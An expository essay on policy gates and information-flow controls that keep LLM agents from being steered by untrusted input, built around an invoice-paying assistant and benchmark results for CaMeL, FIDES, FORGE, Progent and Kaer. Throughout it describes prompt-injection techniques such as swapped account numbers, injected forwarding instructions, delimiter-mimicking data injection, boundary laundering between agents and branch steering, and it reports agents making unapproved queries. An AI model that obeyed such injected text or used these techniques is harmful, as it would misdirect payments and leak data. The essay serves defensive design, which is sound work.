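These results are better evidence that AgentSpec can express the right rules than that people would think of them in time. The researchers wrote the coding agent's rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, and took the driving rules from the project that supplied the scenarios. A separate experiment, in which OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, is more informative about new cases. Given a tenth of the scenarios as examples, the model wrote rules that caught 87% of the remaining risky code and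 71% of the robot's hazards. For driving, it had no example scenarios, and its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Because a gate with these rules would still be deterministic, it would miss the same hazards every time.

### Rules that need memory

The gate can check the limit on a single payment from the request alone, but to check the daily limit it must also use its running total of earlier payments.

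Let T be the total that the gate has allowed so far that day. It allows a payment of x euros to a listed account only if 0 < x ≤ 2,000 and T + x ≤ 5,000, and then adds x to T. Monday's three invoices give these verdicts:

| Proposed payment | Total before | Total if paid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 euros | 0 | 1,800 | Allow |
| 1,900 euros | 1,800 | 3,700 | Allow |
| 1,500 euros | 3,700 | 5,200 | Block |

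The third payment is below the limit for a single payment, and the supplier is on the list. The gate blocks it only because of the first two payments. T never exceeds 5,000, whatever the planner proposes and in whatever order, because T starts at zero, an allowed payment never takes it above 5,000, and a blocked payment leaves it unchanged.

Without the condition 0 < x, the planner could get around the limit by proposing negative payments. A proposed payment of −3,000 euros is below 2,000, and it would reduce T from 3,700 to 700. The gate would then allow another 4,300 euros in payments, even if the bank rejected the negative one.

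The refusal goes back to the planner as text, ideally with the reason. The planner might then leave the invoice until Tuesday, or propose a part-payment of 1,300 euros, which the gate would allow because it brings the total to exactly 5,000. An attacker who controls the planner could use refusals to find the limits, but knowing them doesn't help anyone exceed them. The planner's retries should also be capped, since it may otherwise keep proposing variations. *Production Agent Architecture Methodology* lists a retry budget among the things a designer should specify for each pattern.

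In AgentSpec, a check can use the history of the agent's actions, so a rule could in principle add up the day's earlier payments. But that history covers only one episode. If the assistant starts a new episode for each e-mail, the history starts empty each time, so the day's total has to be stored outside the agent.

Simultaneous requests are another problem. Suppose the total is 3,700 euros and two requests for 1,200 arrive at the same moment. Each would bring the total to 4,900, so separate checks could allow both, and the company would have paid 6,100. The gate has to check the limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. Faramesh uses such a step to stop duplicates of one action, but these are two different payments. Its permits also contain a fingerprint of the state, which could help if the executor compares it with the current state at the moment of payment. The first payment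 changes the total, so the second permit would no longer match.

If the bank doesn't respond, the gate can't determine whether the payment went through, so it should keep the amount in the total until someone finds out. Removing it too early could let the assistant overspend. The finance manager also has to define a day. With a reset at midnight, the assistant could pay 5,000 euros at 23:59 and another 5,000 two minutes later. A limit over any 24-hour period prevents this.

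Ceilings can apply to things other than money. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes a contract for each sub-agent, an agent that takes on part of a larger task. The contract fixes the permitted operations, data sources, effects and budgets before the sub-agent starts. To enforce a cumulative limit, the budgets have to come out of a shared total. If the invoice assistant started three sub-agents, each with its own limit of 5,000 euros, the company could lose 15,000 euros in a day.

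### Offering a menu or a solver

A designer can limit what the planner can propose, instead of relying on the gate to reject every bad action. For example, the invoice assistant's payment tool could accept a supplier's name from a fixed menu, and the executor could fill in the account number from the list. The planner couldn't then propose a payment to a stranger's account, but the gate would still need to check the amount and the daily total.

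*SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) takes this further for runners' training plans. The language model translates the runner's request into calls to a fixed set of functions, for example to make Tuesday an easy run. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, then builds the plan. Its safety rules limit the weekly distance and allow at most two intensive sessions a week, never on consecutive days. No single run can exceed half of that week's distance, and intensive running can't exceed a tenth of it. If the solver finds no valid plan, the model can revise its calls, up to five rounds.

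The researchers compared this with putting the rules in the prompt and with letting the model write its own planning code. They tested five models on 400 combinations of requests and runners, and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, score how well each plan followed the request. The averages were:

| Method | Plans that met every safety rule | Score for following the request (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
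| Rules in the prompt | 79.1% | 69.2 |
| Free code | 97.6% | 80.3 |
| Fixed solver | 100% | 81.5 |

The 100% score is expected because the solver can output only plans that satisfy the rules. The more interesting result is that the restriction did not make the plans worse on average, although two of the five models followed requests slightly better with free code. The safety advantage also depends on the model. GPT-5 met every safety rule in all 400 cases with free code and scored 99.8% with only a prompt. As with the repeated tests of instructions by Ying and colleagues, a perfect score does not rule out failures. In 400 trials, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.75% if the trials are independent.

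Chen and colleagues did not test an alternative in which the model plans freely and a gate rejects any plan that breaks a rule. That design would also release no unsafe plans, but it might take more attempts or end without a plan. They removed requests that conflicted with the rules, so the results don't show what happens when a runner insists on three intensive sessions a week.

A solver's one real advantage over a gate is that it can evaluate several actions together. The gate checks Monday's invoices one at a time and blocks the third, even if that is the only one due the same day. A solver with all three invoices and their due dates could pay the 1,800 and 1,500 euros and leave the 1,900 for Tuesday. But it can only make choices that its designers have put into the model. If a supplier sends a credit note and the menu has no entry for one, the assistant is no more capable than a fixed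 workflow. Menus therefore suit the narrow and risky part of a job, such as the payment itself, while the planner can have more freedom to read mail and search for missing attachments.

### Standards and policy engines

The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* aims to make one set of written rules work across different agent frameworks, so that a company using several agent products doesn't have to build a separate control layer for each. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its work on web security. The standard defines how agent platforms expose hooks, which are points where the platform pauses and calls other software before it continues, and how policies apply through those hooks at run time.

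*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* describes the Agent Control Standard's hooks for events such as tool calls, user messages, memory reads and writes, and sub-agent launches. Its publisher, Pillar Security, contributed to the standard. At each hook, a separate "Guardian Agent" receives the context and can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* mentions only three verdicts: allow, deny and modify. The standard also covers structured logs of agents' decisions and an inventory of each agent's components.

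Hooks provide a place for the decision, but they don't make it deterministic. If a language model made the decision, the verdict could vary like any other model output. Support for the verdicts may also lag behind the standard. MCP and A2A are common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, and the roadmap in a public copy of the ACS repository leaves deny and modify operations in both until its third version.

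Microsoft's separate specification, which has the same initials, comes with a working policy engine. Microsoft defines eight points at which the engine can evaluate a policy, including before and after each tool call. The possible verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, a developer protects an e-mail tool with a policy in Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent. The engine allows, changes or denies each e-mail depending on the message. The software is in public preview, and Microsoft warns that its interfaces may still change.

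The engine is deterministic only in the sense that the same configuration, the same snapshot of the situation and the same responses from any outside components produce the same verdict. Microsoft lists judges among the components that can contribute facts, and a judge could be a language model. If a policy blocks e-mails that a judge flags as suspicious, the engine applies that policy consistently, but the judge may flag the same e-mail in one run and not in another.

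The engine also has no memory that could affect later verdicts, so the host, the application that runs the agent, has to supply a complete snapshot for every call. This makes decisions easy to replay, but it means the host has to keep track of the daily total. If the snapshot shows that the assistant has paid nothing today when it has paid 3,700 euros, the engine will correctly apply the policy to the wrong number and allow the third invoice. The host also carries out the verdict, so a denial stops a payment only if the host's code enforces it.

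## How can the layer stop untrusted data from steering permitted actions?

The rules so far check a proposed payment's account, amount and effect on the day's total. An outsider can still bring about a payment that satisfies all of them. Suppose a dishonest cleaning company on the supplier list e-mails an invoice for 1,900 euros in the electricity supplier's name, but with its own account number. The planner copies that number into a payment request, and the gate allows the payment because the account is on the list and the payment is within both limits.

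The finance manager would object to where the account number came from, because an incoming e-mail shouldn't decide which account the company pays. The gate can enforce that rule only if it has the number's provenance, the record of the sources a value came from. A fixed list of suppliers would stop this particular trick, but the amount would still come from the e-mail, and so might the text of any e-mail the assistant sends. An injected instruction could make the assistant send the company's price agreements to a supplier it often writes to.

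### The confused deputy

This problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns written code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

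No check malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both the operators and the user but no way to specify which it was using, so it used the operators' permission to open the file the user chose. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was originally correct and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler that permission.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred unforgeable tickets, called "capabilities" in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary. Each ticket both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The user would then have had to supply a ticket for the billing file, which he didn't have.

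The invoice assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The finance manager's authority gives it access to the bank account, but whoever writes the invoice supplies the details. The assistant is arguably more vulnerable, because a language model, unlike the compiler, doesn't keep such details separate from its instructions.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as software copies and combines the data. The Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have altered it. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

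When software combines two values, the result is labelled untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. If the inputs have reader lists R₁ and R₂, the result has the list R₁ ∩ R₂. For example, suppose finance, the director and the electricity supplier may read the price agreement, and finance, the director and the personnel office may read the payroll. Only finance and the director may then read a summary of both.

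Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. The confidentiality policy does not prevent prompt injection by itself, but it limits the damage. An attacker might still trigger an e-mail, but only to people already allowed to read its contents.

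Labels are harder to track through a language model than through ordinary code, because there is no reliable way to tell which parts of a prompt affected the model's answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. Once the invoice assistant has read one e-mail from outside, all its later proposals in that episode are untrusted, and the integrity policy would stop it from paying any invoice it had read.

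### A plan written before anyone opens the mail

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. If the finance manager asks the assistant to pay today's electricity invoice, they would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
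2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the mail in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. When the plan needs a detail from the mail, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns values in a fixed format, such as an amount and an invoice number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything derived from it.
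5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags. It returns a verdict to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

The plan might look like this:

```
mail    = read_mail("electricity invoice, today")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and number", mail)
account = look_up_supplier("electricity supplier")
pay(account, invoice.amount, invoice.number)
```

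The cleaning company's trick now fails because the plan takes the account number from the supplier list. A hidden instruction to forward the payroll also fails, because it reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything, and the plan has no step for sending e-mail. A hostile invoice can change only the amount and the invoice number.

Separating the two models protects the list of steps, but not the values that pass through them. In a sample plan from Nikolaou and colleagues, the agent reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's e-mail address in the messages, and writes to that address about a meeting at 3pm. Someone who posts a false address for Bob would receive the message, even though the plan ran as written. The tags show that the address came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient can block the message. But this policy also blocks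 the message when Bob posted his real address, as the user assumed.

The invoice plan has the same difficulty with the amount, which has to come from the mail. A policy that required a trusted amount would block every payment, so the finance manager still needs her two limits. If she asks the assistant to pay all of today's invoices, the supplier's name comes from the mail too. Under Costa and colleagues' rules, the result of a lookup inherits the labels of its arguments, so even an account number from the company's own list would be untrusted. Somebody would have to anticipate this and write an exception for numbers that the list returns. The exception seems reasonable, since the worst outcome is a payment to the wrong listed supplier.

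CaMeL checks each call only when it is about to run, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the plan beforehand. In one of their examples, a security team's agent may disconnect a computer only with approval from the incident response team. CaMeL might detect that the approval is missing only at the last step, after the agent has analysed an alert at length. The extension converts the plan into a diagram of its possible paths. A model checker, a program that searches such diagrams exhaustively, then looks for a path that breaks a rule, so the extension can reject the plan before any tool has run. Because the extension simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

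### Testing the designs on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a text file. The attacker's goals include sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs each task with each goal in the same environment, so 16 banking tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases. The original version has 629 cases in total, and a later version has 949.

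Ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes afterwards to decide whether the user's task and the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want a language model as the judge because the injected text could fool it too. When they published the benchmark, models completed fewer than 66% of tasks when there was no attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases.

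CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, according to the summary in *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026). In a later comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. The developers of SecureClaw, a competing system, had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the test, which may account for part of the difference. CaMeL's results also depend heavily on the model that writes the plans.

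The standard attacks mostly try to make an agent do something extra. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports on attacks that corrupt data instead. The attacker imitates the punctuation that separates one field from the next, so that a model reads part of an untrusted field as a trusted one. An e-mail could, for instance, contain what looks like the start of a second e-mail from the director. The researchers tried 108 such attacks on an undefended agent and on three versions of CaMeL:

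| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Two separate models, no policies | 25.0% |
| Policies, with normal tracking | 23.1% |
| Policies, with strict tracking | 0% |

The policies with normal tracking made almost no difference because the code dropped the untrusted tag when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response. The policies then treated that value as clean. Strict tracking also covers indirect influence, where untrusted data affects a result without being copied into it. The paper cautions that writing complete policies is much harder in real deployments. I would not take reassurance from the earlier score of 0 out of 629, since attacks that try to add a step hardly test whether the tags are right.

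### Hiding untrusted values during the loop

CaMeL's planning model must write a program to handle mail it hasn't read. Like any fixed workflow, the program may fail on a credit note, and replanning creates other problems. Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, keeps the ordinary agent loop instead.

When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no to whether an e-mail is a meeting request. That answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. A policy can therefore let the main model create the calendar entry after reading the answer, with the details passed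 in another variable.

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

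Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding values was not enough on its own. Adding policies reduced both numbers to zero, after the researchers inspected the cases by hand and discarded those that the benchmark had misjudged.

The middle column gives the results when labels spread through the whole conversation. An agent that reads one Slack message can do very little afterwards. FIDES recovers part of the loss, except in the travel tasks. The policies there let most tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked, so the ordinary agent lost nothing, while GPT-4o struggled to use FIDES's variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

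A better model can't recover all of the banking tasks, because many require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore instruct the agent. FIDES correctly applies its policy when it blocks a payment requested in such a file, even if the bill is genuine.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. That is a clean way to test the mechanism, but a company has no list of the fields that future attackers will use. It could mark everything from outside as untrusted, but that would probably block more legitimate work than the table shows.

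### Recording what influenced what

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that connects to an existing agent without changing how it plans. FORGE builds a graph of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, where an arrow from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. When a model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the prompt. FORGE can block actions unnecessarily if the graph has extra arrows, and can let a forbidden action through if an arrow is missing.

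In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then an internal file, and then tries to send an e-mail. FORGE stops it with a rule that, in words, is:

*Block an action if it sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data.*

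"Depends on" is recursive. An event counts as untrusted if it is untrusted input or if any event that leads to it counts as untrusted. The rule therefore still applies if the agent summarises the document and passes the summary to a second agent, which writes the e-mail. A check of the final call alone would find an ordinary e-mail. The rule would allow an external e-mail that depends only on the vendor's document, because nothing sensitive would leave the company.

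FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a language from database research. Such recursive definitions are short in Datalog, and every query on a finite set of facts has one definite answer. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied. In one workload with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

The graph can also record approvals. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a drug-safety system whose agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying records at the US Food and Drug Administration. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With it they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Approval for one agent session did not carry over to the next.

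For AgentDojo, the researchers wrote a policy that avoids some of the spread of labels by checking individual arguments. It asks whether the user requested the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. A payment can then go ahead in a conversation that contains untrusted text, as long as its own details pass. They compared this with FIDES's policy, with no enforcement, and with a filter in which a language model selects the permitted tools in advance. The agent again used GPT-4o, and software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

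| Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked every harmful call. Without these, the last two rates fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successes affected the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

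The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. Palumbo and colleagues applied its policy to AgentDojo's built-in agent, which is not designed to hide untrusted values in variables. Costa and colleagues' own results for the full FIDES planner average about 52% of tasks completed, weighted by the number of tasks. FORGE's provenance policy completed 57.3% without the repeated requests, so its real advantage may be small. Both figures are well below the 79% that the same agent completed with no defence.

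### When one agent instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still be insecure together. In its demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent retrieves the records, one of which contains an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The coordinator's planning model never reads the records, but its program inserts the summary into a request to a third agent, which handles notifications. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the injected instruction and adds the e-mail to its plan.

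Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the data loses its untrusted status when it moves between agents. To prevent it, they split each request into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The variables keep their tags when they are passed between agents.

They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and setting. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the split requests. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. Success rates differed widely between models. For example, without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1 and none on the newer GPT-5.5.

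Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models no longer need this protection, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and other researchers using attacks that adapt to the target have had some success against every leading model they tested. However, on a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The split requests lowered those two models' success rate by less than one further point.

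### Choosing a branch of the plan

Untrusted data can affect what happens next even when all data is tagged correctly, because most useful plans contain conditions. The finance manager might ask the assistant to pay an e-mailed bill if it is a final invoice and file it if it is an estimate. The planning model writes both branches in advance, and the e-mail determines which one runs. A supplier can therefore get paid early by labeling an estimate as a final invoice, without adding any steps to the plan.

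*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents need plans with many more branches because they can't know in advance which windows and buttons will appear. An attacker can put a fake button on a web page so that the agent takes a dangerous path already in its plan, which the paper calls branch steering. Keeping the agent's steps within the plan did not remove this problem, so the researchers tried redundant checks as a mitigation.

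The person who approves such a plan therefore has to accept every branch, including those she expects never to run. A policy can require each branch's condition to use only trusted data, but then the assistant can't sort mail by its contents. Branches can also leak information. If the assistant e-mails a supplier only when the company's balance is low, the supplier learns something about the balance from receiving the e-mail. FIDES's guarantee covers direct copying of data but not this kind of inference, because blocking it would rule out too many ordinary tasks and no monitor can enforce such a rule exactly.

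### Correct labels on false values

A value from an approved source can still be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues study agents that schedule maintenance for industrial machines. An attacker who slightly alters the sensor readings can make the prediction software report that a healthy machine has three operating cycles left. The agent is allowed to order maintenance, and the number came from the approved software, so a provenance check does not block the order.

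Their own monitor checks whether the number is physically possible. A machine's remaining life can't increase by itself, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so a sudden drop to three is suspicious, and the monitor sends such cases to a person. But it checks only how urgent the maintenance is, so an injected instruction that changes another field of the work order still gets through.

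For invoices, the comparable check is against the purchase order and the delivery record. If the electricity supplier bills 1,900 euros instead of 1,200 in a genuine e-mail, with the correct account number and every label accurate, the gate can catch the overcharge only if the company has its own record of what it agreed to pay.

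## How can a plan change without widening its scope?

If the bank switches off the interface the invoice assistant uses to send payments and offers a new one, an assistant that can only repeat its original steps will keep calling the old interface until somebody intervenes. Letting the assistant rewrite everything, including its own permissions, may allow it to find the new interface, but a fraudulent e-mail might then also lead it to add a stranger to the supplier list.

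Separating the plan (the steps the planner has chosen) from the scope (the steps it is allowed to take) lets the plan change without widening the scope. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a sequence of steps, each with an action, its inputs and its outputs. A policy permits some steps and not others, so it determines a set of permitted plans, usually with many members. The invoice assistant can pay the electricity bill before or after the cleaning bill, or leave one of them until Tuesday, and still follow the finance manager's rules. Replanning exchanges one permitted plan for another, and the set of permitted plans changes only if the policy does.

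### Why fixed plans and fixed permissions break

Xiang and colleagues object to designs such as CaMeL, which writes a plan before it reads any outside data and then follows it. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the address in its plan returns an error because the service has moved. To finish, the agent has to read the updated documentation, switch to the new address and adapt its code to a different reply format. A programmer could add a branch for this case, but not for every error an agent might meet while repairing software, where each fix changes what fails next.

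They argue that permissions have to change too. CaMeL's rule for the money-transfer tool in AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user's own request. This blocks a request to pay the bill in a particular e-mail, because the account details are in the bill. The rule is also too loose, since it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If a user asks the agent to repay Joe for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, an instruction planted on the web page can inflate the payment. Rules written for a single task can also omit a permission the agent turns out to need. An agent investigating a crash may discover only halfway through that the evidence is in a log file it has no permission to read.

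These examples are convincing evidence that someone sometimes has to extend an agent's permissions, but they come from a position paper without experiments and don't show how often this happens. According to a count the paper cites, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a new plan or new permissions, so designs that allow neither probably look better on that benchmark than they would in practice.

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent gains from more freedom to revise its plan while its permissions stay the same. The agent wrote a program. Partway through the program's run, a reviewing model could leave it alone, change the data in its next tool call, or replace the rest of it, depending on the test condition.

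The gains from full freedom were small and mixed. On 20 file-management tasks, a reviewer in reasoning mode raised the number completed from 13 to 15 or 16, while a fast reviewer left it at 13 or reduced it, once to 10. On 585 tasks with everyday apps, the number completed rose from 414 to 416. Agents in every condition could still replan when the current piece of code had finished, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an agent that can never replan.

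Letting permissions follow the plan creates the opposite problem. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) rejects two obvious ways to do it. Developers could write a policy that covers every agent and step that might become necessary, but it would hardly restrict anything. Software could instead write a new policy at each step from what the agents have reported so far, but an attacker who controls part of that text would also control part of the policy.

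### Progent's subset test

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model propose new permissions during a task and leave it to ordinary software to decide whether they take effect. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular arguments. Prohibitions take priority, and the gate blocks any call that no rule covers. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, the software checks whether

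A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, the new policy takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

There are too many possible calls to compare one by one, so Progent has a constraint solver look for a counterexample, which is a call that P′ allows and P blocks. Suppose P allows payments of up to 2,000 euros to any account on the supplier list, and P′ allows payments of up to 1,200 euros to the electricity supplier only. A counterexample would need an amount that is both at most 1,200 and above 2,000, or an electricity supplier account that is missing from the list. Neither exists, so the change takes effect without approval. If P′ raised the limit to 2,500 euros, a payment of 2,100 would be a counterexample. Replacing a listed account with an unlisted one also fails the test, even though the number of allowed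 accounts doesn't grow.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that e-mail. Carrying out the list turns out to require posting a summary of the user's recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read mail, look up Slack details and post messages. Someone has to approve this expansion. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name, and the restriction takes effect automatically. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the model follows it and proposes permission to send e-mail, the solver detects another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

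Between approvals, each new policy can allow only what the previous one allowed, so the allowed sets are nested: A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂), and so on. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker dictates every policy the model proposes, for the same reason that a correct gate blocks forbidden actions whatever the planner proposes.

The solver can't determine which expansions are legitimate. In the example, the useful request for Slack access and the harmful request to send e-mail both came from text in the user's mail. The test only ensures that neither takes effect until someone has decided whether to allow it. The test also doesn't check the initial policy, which a language model writes from the user's request. If that policy is too broad, every later policy can be just as broad.

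A company can limit this risk with fixed rules of its own, which Progent applies before the model's policy for the task. Shi and colleagues claim that the combination never allows a call outside the set that the fixed rules allow. Their algorithm doesn't fully guarantee this, because a call that the fixed rules don't mention goes on to the model's policy, which may allow it. Calls that a fixed rule forbids stay blocked. The finance manager should therefore write her limit as a ban on payments above 2,000 euros. If she only permitted payments up to 2,000 euros, the model's policy could still allow larger ones.

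### How Progent performed

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as without a defence.

These figures aren't evidence for monotonic confinement, because the software approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a user who agrees to everything. In this setting, the subset test never stops a change, so the results measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. It did this quite well. When the initial policy was never updated, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

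Automatically rejecting every expansion was the most secure setting without a human reviewer. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. But that result depends partly on the researchers' assumption of a careful reviewer, who would never give unrestricted access to a payment tool or add a malicious address to a list of recipients. Real reviewers may find the decision harder. Most of the successful attacks in Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

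Expansions made up 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo, so asking a user about each one would be a light burden. But few AgentDojo tasks require new permissions, so agents in less predictable work would probably ask more often.

Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent because the model that updates the policy reads unfiltered text from outside, so an attacker can write text aimed at that model. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind, again with automatic approval, and found only slightly higher success rates. The criticism matters most when approval is automatic, because otherwise an attacker who controls the updates can only narrow the policy or send requests to the approver. Narrowing the policy can still do some harm. For example, an e-mail might trick the model into removing the electricity supplier from the policy, leaving the bill unpaid until someone restored the permission.

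### What the subset test misses

A(P) is a set of individual calls, so the test can't detect a danger that arises only from combining them. The finance manager may have allowed the assistant to read the payroll and to e-mail the cleaning company. A new plan that reads the payroll and then e-mails the company could leak the payroll, even though the set of allowed calls hasn't changed. The test has the same problem with cumulative limits, such as the daily total.

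The test also doesn't prevent harm from calls that are already allowed. Shi and colleagues mention attacks that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They excluded two such attacks, which steer the agent towards a different hotel, from their AgentDojo tests because Progent isn't meant to stop them. Progent also can't stop an attack that only changes what the agent tells the user.

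Other systems rarely offer guarantees for a whole plan either. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents, found by searching six databases in May 2026. Checks during execution were the most mature way of enforcing rules, but their guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a task. No system gave a formal safety guarantee for a whole task's plan, and Dantas and colleagues rank this among the most important open problems. They give the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating because each claim rests on only one or two studies. If few systems can verify a whole original plan, even fewer can verify its replacement mid-task. Mallick and colleagues found no existing system that protected replanning from attack.

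### Repairing a plan from a fixed set of options

Kaer, a system Mallick and colleagues built for teams of agents, checks the whole plan each time it changes. A language model writes the plan, and a trusted program called the orchestrator gives the subtasks to specialised agents one at a time. If a subtask fails, the model revises the plan. Any of the agents may be malicious.

In an ordinary team, an agent that fails explains the problem in its own words, and the planning model reads the explanation. A malicious coding agent can use its explanation to get the planner to run a script that sends secret access keys to an outside address. In Kaer, the planner receives one or more of 13 fixed failure reasons, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found", and never reads anything the agents write. Like the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, these reasons cannot contain an injected instruction.

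The planner then has seven operations with which to repair the plan. It can run a subtask again, change its instructions, its permitted tools or its agent, add a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier results a subtask receives. It can't alter anything already finished. These operations alone would not limit the outcome, because a long enough series of them could produce almost any plan. The orchestrator therefore applies the repair to a copy and accepts it only if the whole new plan meets four conditions:

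- Each subtask uses only tools that its agent offers.
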